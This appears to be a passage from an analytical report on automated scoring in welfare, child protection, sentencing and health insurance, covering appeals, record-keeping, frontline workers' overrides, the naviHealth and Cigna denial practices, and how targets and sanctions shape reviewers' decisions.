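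The plaintiffs also weren't disputing decisions about themselves, as Dana or Maria would be. After a relative died in a terrorist attack, for instance, the Gonzalez family sued Google for recommending Islamic State videos to other people. We can't tell from the six cases whether a rejected applicant who could test the software would win more often. A trial that gave the tool to some applicants and not to others would be much better evidence.

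### Who holds the record

A right to test also depends on what the organisation has kept. *Beyond Explanation* would require the organisation to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If the organisation hadn't saved that version, the forum would presume in the affected person's favour. Without a rule like this, an organisation could benefit from its own poor record-keeping, even if it never claimed the software was a trade secret.

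A complete log can still leave out what the person needs. Dana's log doesn't show how the agency treated anyone else, or what score a different entry would have produced. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) obtained a $365,000 settlement from a company it accused of using software to reject older applicants. According to the EEOC's complaint, the age filter was discovered when a rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a more recent birth date and the company offered an interview. The record of the first application alone could not have revealed the filter.

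Logs also tend to record what the organisation did rather than what reached the person. The Boston housing authority generally gave applicants about ten days to answer its letters, and removed them from the waiting list if they didn't reply in time. It used certified mail, which requires a signature on delivery, but its deputy director wondered whether people were receiving the letters warning them of a possible denial. One employee waited a couple of extra days before sending a denial to someone whose address was a homeless shelter. Another applicant had been checking her place on the waiting list for about ten years when she found that her name was no longer on it, and staff told her to reapply.

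Karusala and colleagues describe how charity workers near Chennai responded when officials claimed that they had never received an application. The workers told families to copy and date every form, and they asked the official to sign the copy at each follow-up meeting. This gave the families their own log, but keeping it required copying fees, long journeys and unpaid days off work. The most persistent follow-ups also required a charity worker.

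### South Africa's appeals against the same data

An appeal may be of little use if the reviewer looks only at the data behind the original decision. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for people with almost no income, and it now pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, regulations in 2022 limited applications to an online form and in many cases treated the automated result as definitive. The number of beneficiaries fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some people will have had too much income to qualify, so the fall doesn't measure wrongful refusals.

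Suppose an unemployed man receives 700 rand from his sister to buy medicine for their mother. The income limit is 624 rand, so the bank check finds his income too high. His log correctly shows the deposit, the date and the limit, and the explanation he gets accurately states the reason, but neither records whose money it was. Gaffley notes that the check could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money received for someone else. Appeals could also be made only online.

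In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found the bank and database checks unlawful. It also objected to an appeals process that repeated the same flawed verification, as allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports. If the man in the example appeals, a second check of his account will find the same 700 rand. A right to test would let him rerun the check without the deposit and see the refusal change to an approval, but this would only confirm that the software had applied the rule. He needs someone who can decide that his sister's money isn't income.

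The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which brought the case, put the database error rate at 33 per cent and the rejection rate on appeal at 99 per cent. These are one side's figures in a lawsuit. Where an appeal repeats the original check, a high rejection rate mainly shows that the check produces consistent results, although nearly all the refusals could in principle have been right.

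The online form kept some people out. About 14 per cent of eligible people have no internet access, the two groups say in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). Judge Leonard Twala found that the form had an "ulterior purpose" of reducing uptake, which helped the authorities stay within budget, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). The government has defended the checks as due diligence against paying people in error, and the National Treasury argues that the country can't afford to comply with the ruling.

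The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) reports that the High Court's findings did not immediately lead to changes in the system. Nineteen months after the groups won, applicants still did not know whether the checks would have to change.

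### Winning more than once

The benefit of winning an individual appeal can be short-lived too. Gary Bent, a Medicare Advantage patient, won two appeals to continue his post-acute care and then received a third denial. His family had to be ready to appeal again each time while he was still ill.

Suppose a family in that position has a 90 per cent chance of filing each appeal, and an 80 per cent chance of winning if they do. They would overturn one denial 72 per cent of the time, but three in a row only 37 per cent. The insurer's reversal rate for filed appeals is 80 per cent in both cases.

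## When do frontline workers depart from a score?

Dana would not have needed to appeal if the caseworker had doubted the score of 87 and asked for payslips first, as the rules allowed. Much of the research on how workers use this freedom builds on the work of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky.

### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, drew on research about police officers, teachers and lower court judges in American cities. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who constantly deal with citizens, have considerable independence in their work, and can greatly affect people's lives. Their clients, such as criminal suspects, mostly have no choice about dealing with them.

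Lipsky was most interested in settings where these jobs are hard to do properly. Workers there have too little time or information, and people threaten them or challenge their authority. The public also has conflicting or impossible expectations of them. For example, people expect a judge to treat all defendants alike and consider each case on its merits, while getting through tens of thousands of cases a year.

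Frontline workers cope by simplifying. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may not have time to find out who started it, so he arrests both men. Judges set bail without knowing much about the defendant because clearing the court list has become everyone's priority.

These shortcuts give workers power over policy. A legislature may promise every defendant a hearing, but if judges have only two minutes for each, defendants get two-minute hearings. Vague goals also give workers this power. An agency that tells caseworkers both to stop fraud and to protect vulnerable tenants leaves them to decide, claim by claim, which instruction matters more. Many of them might willingly give up this power if it shortened their queue of cases.

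The shortcuts also favour some clients over others. Lipsky cites reports that police were lenient with offenders who seemed sorry and harsh with those who showed disrespect. He thought agencies responded poorly to demands from poor and minority groups partly because clients had little influence over what counted as doing the job well.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* criticises Lipsky for setting aside the discretion of senior managers, who can help create the shortages and contradictory policies that frontline workers face. Dana's caseworker spent forty seconds on her claim partly because of a decision about how many caseworkers to hire.

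### What a score changes

Researchers disagree about whether computers reduce discretion. An online form that rejects incomplete applications takes a choice away from the clerk, who might once have let a homeless applicant leave the address blank. The choice moves to the people who design the form and decide whether the address is compulsory. Software can also let a worker do more, for instance by showing her records she would never have had time to request.

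An advisory score leaves workers formally free to decide, but it changes how much effort each option takes. Once the screen shows an 87, Dana's caseworker needs a reason to continue the payment, whereas without a score she would have needed a reason to stop it. The score also gives her a ready-made way to simplify the case, which Lipsky's workers had to invent for themselves, so a busy caseworker has good reason to welcome it.

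### Police officers and judges who ignored the software

The sociologist Sarah Brayne observed Los Angeles police officers who worked with PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen. Angèle Christin, also a sociologist, studied prosecutors and judges who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Pruss (2023), summarising this research in *Ghosting the Machine*, writes that both groups felt threatened by technology that their superiors could use to monitor them and limit their discretion. They responded by dragging their feet or by manipulating the data until the system was useless. In a 2021 article, Brayne and Christin argued that discretion had moved to less visible parts of these organisations, where it was harder to hold anyone to account.

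We can't infer from this resistance that the officers thought the predictions were wrong, because an officer who dislikes being tracked has a reason to obstruct even an accurate program. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, so its officers' accounts describe past practice.

Some forms of resistance never appear in an override rate, the share of recommendations that workers reject. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) note in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* that child welfare workers who know a tool's weaknesses sometimes change what they enter to get a different result. Suppose a worker expects that "neglect" will produce a high score for a family she considers safe, so she enters "housing problem" instead. The log will record that she agreed with a low score, although she chose her entry to produce it.

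The judges in Pruss's own study could openly ignore their risk assessment tool. Pennsylvania introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to the usual sentences. It adds up points for factors such as age, gender and previous convictions. If the total is low or high, the judge sees the words "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report from the probation department. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, which some called "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

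Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticised this tool, so a general distrust of algorithms poorly explains why judges neglected it. Pruss attributes the neglect to three organisational factors. Counties already had their own customs about ordering background reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. The commission had also removed the tool's most controversial features one at a time, after more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. An earlier version showed judges the score and how it compared with other people's, but the final version showed only a small text box.

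Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed probably knew more than most about risk tools. But the commission's own early analysis supports her account, because it found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

### Workers who answer for decisions they did not make

A Pennsylvania judge can ignore a text box without asking anyone, but most workers have less freedom. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the software they used. The six doctors treated the software's output as advice and made the final decision themselves. The five finance workers, mostly bankers, had to tell customers about loan decisions that an automated system had made.

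One of these bankers said of refused applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two customers in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other. The system approved only one of them, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers thought the system had not properly taken into account that some bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They had little opportunity to add this information or change the result. Because they could hardly override the system, a count of their overrides would not show what they thought of it.

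Workers in the management group could depart from the software but had to defend doing so. A recruiting director said his team usually followed the recommendation: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." At a chain whose software assigned staff to stations, someone came by to check that the staff were following it. The staff complied for a while after each visit, then went back to arranging the work as they liked. An analyst at another company complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work, which is a fair objection where one person's task depends on another's.

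The study had 16 participants and a different kind of system in each industry, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital. The interviews also date from 2024 or earlier, because Lee and colleagues published the design exercise from the same sessions that year, so they don't cover software introduced since then.

From 2014, Poland's employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Researchers suggested that clerks had no time to go into the details, feared trouble with their supervisors, or believed the process was objective. The country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for profiling in 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year.

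### Why workers agree with a score

Each of the Polish explanations would produce the same low override rate. A clerk may have considered the case and concluded that the profile is right. She may accept the profile out of habit. Or she may think it is wrong but accept it because changing it would get her into trouble or because the software prevents changes.

Accepting scores by habit can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two kinds of error. In a commission error, the worker acts on a bad recommendation, as when a caseworker stops Dana's benefit even though accurate payslips are already in the file. In an omission error, the worker misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Earlier studies found that time pressure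 and complicated tasks can increase automation bias, while having to justify decisions to others reduces it. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and ignore useful recommendations after seeing the software get something wrong.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias, which would lead people to follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second.

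The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They found no selective adherence in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, and again no automation bias. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

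The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people trust a prediction more simply because a computer made it. They are weaker evidence about how a caseworker with a long queue would act, because participants had no manager who would see their decisions. Comparing an algorithm with an expert also doesn't show whether people defer too much to both.

In a real agency, several kinds of data could help distinguish the reasons workers agree with a score. The table shows the pattern each reason would produce if it were the only one.

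| Why the worker agrees | Her decision before she sees the score | Her response to a score known to be wrong | If overrides no longer need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the score is right | Usually matches the score | Finds the error and overrides | Little change |
| She defers by habit | May differ, but she then follows the score | Misses the error and accepts the score | Little change |
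| She disagrees but cannot act | Differs, and in private she stands by it | Notices the error but accepts the score | More overrides |

Most workers will have mixed reasons for following a score. Suppose a reviewer upholds 96 of the 100 stops that the software recommends. She had recorded her own decision on each case before seeing the scores, and in 80 of the 96 she had also chosen to stop the payment. In the other 16 she signed against her first opinion. She tells a researcher in confidence that she still thinks 12 of those 16 payments should have continued. Constraint explains those 12. She changed her mind about the remaining four, but that isn't necessarily automation bias, because an accurate score can be a good reason to reconsider.

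An ordinary log contains none of this, and it has to be collected carefully. Recording a reviewer's first opinion may make them less likely to defer to the score, and an agency can't ethically plant false scores in real cases if someone could lose their rent as a result. However, software occasionally produces wrong scores by accident.

### The Allegheny glitch

One such accident happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. The tool uses public records to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely it is that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, or that someone will report the family again. If the placement score reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory"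 flag, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

Because of a glitch, the software sometimes calculated the score from incorrect data, such as a zero in place of a record of earlier contact with the authorities. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones call workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

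The call workers took the tool into account but did not follow it automatically. Among cases that would have received a mandatory flag if calculated correctly, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool's introduction to 71 per cent afterwards. But they overrode 34 per cent of the mandatory flags that appeared on screen, choosing not to investigate, and 43 per cent of those produced by the glitch.

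Call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. After the investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but only 15 per cent of the others. This suggests the call workers had recognised real problems, though opening a case is a judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

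Scores that were too high had much less effect on the call workers' decisions, except at the top of the scale. A family has more reason to contest a score that is too high, so the workers' success in spotting neglected risks is weaker evidence of how well they would protect someone in Dana's position.

They also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records in a separate system, and had all learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers who started later would do as well. The county has since fixed the main fault, and it replaced the original model in late 2018.

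In a 2022 study of four years of call workers' decisions, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found a 9 per cent difference between the rates at which workers sent Black and white children's cases for investigation. The difference would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the algorithm alone. According to Pruss, the workers kept the difference smaller by assessing each case as a whole and adjusting for the tool's limitations. In another 2022 study, Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed workers at the agency. They found that workers drew on details the model lacked, but that the agency's expectations about using the tool also affected how far they relied on it.

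Newer software can read some of those details. Moon and colleagues used language models to track, from caseworkers' notes, whether families at a large Canadian child welfare agency were making progress towards agreed goals. The models could identify progress and departures from the plan, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise. Practitioners would have found help with these developments more useful.

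### The case against overrides

Letting workers override a score can make decisions worse. In decades of research, statistical models have outperformed experts at many prediction tasks, and people given a model's predictions often still do worse than the model alone. To override a score well, a worker has to know which predictions are wrong, which is harder than knowing that some are.

Suppose software recommends stopping 1,000 payments and is wrong about 100 of them. A caseworker who overrides one recommendation in ten at random will correctly allow about 10 payments and wrongly allow about 90, so she will make about 80 fewer correct decisions than if she had accepted every recommendation. If she instead overrides 40 of the wrong recommendations and 30 of the correct ones, she will make 10 more correct decisions than if she had accepted them all.

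Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong ones that she overrides, and *b* the share of correct ones that she overrides. Her overrides increase the number of correct decisions only if

*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*.

When one recommendation in ten is wrong, *a* has to be more than nine times *b*. The more accurate the software, the more selective she has to be. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. If wrongly stopping somebody's rent payment does three times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, *a* only has to be more than three times *b*.

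The Allegheny call workers don't look very selective by this standard. They overrode 43 per cent of the wrong flags and 34 per cent of all flags. Unless at least about 40 per cent of flags were wrong, most of their overrides went against flags that the software had calculated correctly. But a correctly calculated flag meant only that the model predicted a high risk of placement outside the home. The call worker had to decide whether to investigate now, and could have good reasons not to, such as a recent investigation of the same family. We can't count these overrides as mistakes without knowing what the right decision was.

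Evidence from the courts is less favourable to discretion. In a 2019 working paper, the economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky, which had introduced risk scores as part of a bail reform. The scores recommended leniency for defendants at low or moderate risk, and judges could override them. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that racial disparities grew for two reasons. Judges overrode the lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the recommendations more often, so the statewide gap could have grown even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. According to Pruss, the tool did not increase the number of people released.

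Albright measured who received leniency, not whether the judges predicted correctly, so the results don't contradict the finding that Allegheny's workers caught errors. Overrides can correct some mistakes and still burden one group more than another. Kentucky switched to a different risk tool in 2013, and its judges may have responded differently to the new one.

A judge's overrides are difficult to check for accuracy. If a judge detains someone whose score favoured release, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Child welfare has the same problem, because the county may never learn what happened in a family that a call worker decided not to investigate. Researchers have to estimate these missing outcomes.

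The type of mistake also affects whether people catch it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland, where human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, and they tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones. This gave defendants some protection from errors that would have lengthened their sentences. A family with an inflated score in Allegheny could usually expect less help from the call worker.

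Letting judges depart from a risk score can help one group of defendants and harm another in the same court system. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, according to research that Pruss cites. Requiring judges to follow the score might have reduced that disparity, but the same research found that young defendants would then have received longer sentences, because the tool rated youth as a risk.

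## How do targets, workload and discipline shape what a reviewer decides?

Managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles requests for care after a hospital stay, measured how closely patients' stays matched a software prediction, whereas Pennsylvania's judges had no manager telling them to follow their risk tool. STAT reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman described naviHealth's practice in four stories in 2023, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. Their evidence includes internal documents and interviews with a few current and former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth disputes central parts of the account.

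### What nH Predict computes, and who decides

A naviHealth case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters a patient's diagnosis and other medical problems into nH Predict and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software uses data on similar patients to estimate how much therapy this one will need, how many days they will stay in the nursing home, and when they should leave. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it took minutes to estimate a stay of 17 days.

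The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay. The database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so if insurers ended some of their stays too early, those short stays could make later predictions shorter. An average is a poor guide for anyone much sicker than the patients used to calculate it.

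The case manager collects the medical records and decides whether to press for more paid days or recommend that payment stop. Only a physician reviewer, whom the company calls a medical director, can refuse payment. On paper, both a clinician who speaks to the patient and a doctor consider each case before payment ends.

NaviHealth says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need. It denies using the tool to make coverage decisions, which it says depend on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. But the estimate could still influence its doctors. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth doctor cited that figure when arguing that she had recovered enough to leave, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She still couldn't dress herself or use a walker without help. More than a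 year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the purchase can't explain every case in which a doctor relied on the prediction.

### From 3 per cent to 1 per cent

UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth in May 2020. Former employees said that managers then began to challenge attempts to keep patients beyond the date predicted by the nH Predict algorithm, and asked whether staff who repeatedly tried to do so needed retraining. Several of these employees found nH Predict helpful for understanding what a patient needed, but objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

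One training document told case managers that if a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should point out that the software had compared the patient with similar people and ask why this one would be any different. NaviHealth says it wanted the question to draw out evidence for a longer stay. A nurse might have such evidence, but the question still puts the burden on her to show that the prediction is wrong.

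In 2021 staff in at least two states complained internally that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. "These IVs are pretty clear cut-and-dried," one employee wrote. When staff complained that one doctor repeatedly overturned their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the doctor wasn't necessarily reading everything they produced. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center cautioned that determining whether the refusals broke Medicare's rules would require the full details of each case.

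For 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the days the software predicted. For 2023, it lowered the margin to less than 1 per cent. The company says it calculates the figure from company-wide data and uses it alongside several other measures. It also says it doesn't apply the figure to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, remembers her supervisors telling her that her own length-of-stay target was below 3 per cent, and later below 1. NaviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in the spring of 2023. By her own account, she had missed both the target and paperwork deadlines, so her dismissal can't be attributed to the target alone. She blamed the missed deadlines on her workload. Another case manager had 27 patients, and had as many as 40 in one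 recent week.

Supervisors also kept track of appeals. Lynch's supervisor told her that her appeals were high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. Another former case manager refused to phone patients with this question because it felt "almost like a threat". The company says it asks to learn about unresolved problems. A third former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so the review could start again. This may help explain the repeated denials that Gary Bent's family faced.

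Lynch told angry relatives that she was only a messenger. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame for an automated system's failures despite having little control over it. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the system and the organisation behind it. The term fits naviHealth's physician reviewers less well, because they had the authority to approve more days. But they too may take the blame for a decision that the prediction influenced, since UnitedHealth says medical directors, not a tool, make every adverse decision.

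### Six extra days for thirty patients

Suppose a case manager has 30 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, or 600 days in total. The target applied to the total, so a 1 per cent target allows her six extra days, just under five hours per patient. One patient who needs another week would exceed the allowance. A 3 per cent target would have allowed 18 extra days, enough for two such patients.

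The 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 goals didn't mention these, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable. If short stays count towards the total, a patient who goes back to hospital after five days takes 15 days off it, which brings the case manager closer to her target. Two others could then each stay an extra week without using any of the six-day allowance.

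Chance also matters for a group this small. Suppose the predictions are right on average and every patient leaves when they are ready, but individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. The standard deviation of the total stay for 30 patients is then 8 × √30, or about 44 days. A case manager who makes no mistakes would still exceed her six-day allowance with about 45 per cent of such caseloads.

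For 30,000 patients, 1 per cent allows 6,000 extra days, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 1,400, so the company would almost never miss the target by chance. It therefore matters a great deal whether naviHealth applied the 1 per cent to the whole company, as its spokesperson said, or to each case manager, as Lynch remembered. STAT also obtained a presentation of case managers' monthly results against the target, which is some evidence that managers looked at smaller groups.

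### What a sanction does to the decision

A simple model shows how discipline could affect a reviewer who is free to override. She departs from the recommendation if

*p* × *V* > *c* + *s*.

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *V* is the value she places on correcting an error, and *c* is the burden of the extra time. The expected sanction, *s*, is the chance of a penalty multiplied by how bad it would be for her.

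Suppose we measure what matters to a reviewer in the minutes of unpaid work she would do for it. She would work 100 minutes to correct an error she was sure of, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this recommendation is wrong. Overriding it is worth 30 minutes to her and takes 20, so she overrides it. Now suppose her manager gives a warning for one override in 20, and she would work 400 minutes to avoid a warning. That risk adds 20 minutes to the 20 the override takes. The total is more than 30, so she accepts the recommendation, even though the score, the patient's file and her opinion of the case have not changed. The log will show her approval but not the reason for it.

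The table applies this to 100 recommendations, of which 32 are wrong. She judges the chance of error accurately, putting it at 10 per cent in 40 cases, 30 per cent in 30 cases, 50 per cent in 20 and 90 per cent in 10.

| Expected sanction | Chance of error must exceed | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60 | 28 | 32 |
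| 20 minutes | 40% | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| 50 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 minutes | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a sanction of 50 minutes, 90 per cent of her overrides are right, compared with 47 per cent with no sanction, but she leaves 23 wrong recommendations in place instead of four. A manager who looked only at the percentage of overrides that were right would miss these extra errors and think discipline had improved her judgement.

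If all mistakes are equally serious, a sanction of 20 or 50 minutes leaves 24 mistakes in total, compared with 36 without one. If wrongly ending someone's care does three times as much harm as wrongly paying for it, the reviewer does the least harm with no sanction. A penalty for leaving errors uncorrected would raise *V* and push her the other way. STAT described naviHealth's target as penalising stays that ran too long, and the documents it reported contained no matching target for stays that ended too soon.

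### The personnel files in the Lokken case

Personnel records may contain evidence about sanctions that logs lack. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, including the estate of Gene Lokken, asked for naviHealth's performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records. UnitedHealth Group called the request for pay and disciplinary records irrelevant and burdensome in its *Defendants Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

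In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of the request. She refused to order the records of all naviHealth employees, but UnitedHealth must produce records going back to November 2017 for those care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. The National Law Review listed this request as denied, which is wrong for these staff.

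UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records could show whether it evaluated and disciplined these staff differently afterwards. Elkins also cited a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth introduced the contractor and the tool together, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

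The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. The surviving claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide. A court could therefore settle them by establishing who decided, without testing whether the predictions were accurate.

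In May 2026, the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action on behalf of other policyholders.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Time pressure can reduce overrides even if nobody threatens a reviewer. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna will pay for the procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds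 on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of work. At four minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors. This rough calculation supports the argument by Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors. He also argued that it would add to the cost of medicine.

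The savings per claim were small too. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often just paid cheaper claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save 2.4 million dollars, or about 135 dollars per claim. With savings that small, the denials saved money only if doctors spent very little time on them. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

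Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had designed the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. A Cigna patient might still receive an unexpected bill, but a refusal at naviHealth could end a nursing home stay.

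Cigna also tracked doctors who reviewed cases individually. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who checked nurses' recommendations before deciding whether to pay. She found one file that gave the wrong body part for a scan, and another that named a newborn's mother as the patient. A monthly spreadsheet compared her output with that of more than 70 colleagues and allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval.

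In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a productivity score of at least 70 per cent, and warned that she could lose her job. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced most doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases by the allotted times and dividing by the hours worked. Under that formula, a doctor with only four-minute cases could spend an average of 5 minutes 43 seconds on each and still reach 70 per cent. Day and others asked how often appeals had overturned the medical directors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell them.

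Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it didn't use the spreadsheet to evaluate doctors, though managers might discuss it with someone far out of line with their peers. It also denied that pressure for speed encourages refusals, arguing that approving every claim would be quicker. Another former Cigna doctor said that refusing was much faster, since nurses supplied wording that a doctor could use to justify it. If so, most of the extra time in the model falls on the doctor who disagrees with a recommended denial. Comparing how long the same doctors took to approve and to refuse claims would help settle the dispute.

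### Contractors paid from savings

Traditional Medicare now pays some contractors according to how much spending their refusals prevent. The payments are part of a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started in January 2026. Patients in six states need advance approval for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. If a provider doesn't ask in advance, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays. In each state, one technology company handles the reviews, using tools such as artificial intelligence.

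Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn a share of the savings when it refuses a request or claim that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts that share at up to 25 per cent and reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

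As safeguards, CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, audits the decisions, and reduces payment for inaccurate or late ones. A contractor is paid only once per patient for a given service, must cover the cost of handling repeat requests, and loses the payment if the provider later succeeds with a new request or an appeal.

The last safeguard works only if somebody persists. Suppose a contractor earns 200 dollars for each wrongful refusal but loses that payment if the refusal is overturned. If 30 per cent are overturned, it keeps an average of 140 dollars per wrongful refusal, before costs and penalties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a provider can appeal against a refused advance request only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A doctor who won't take that financial risk can only resubmit the request. Audits are especially important because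 they can find wrongful refusals that nobody challenged.

These payments go to the company, and CMS's description doesn't cover how each contractor sets workloads or appraises its clinicians. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) gives early figures for Texas, where the contractor approved about 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after physician review. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved after review. Physicians there were evidently willing to depart from the initial result, although these figures cover one state in the first months of the pilot.

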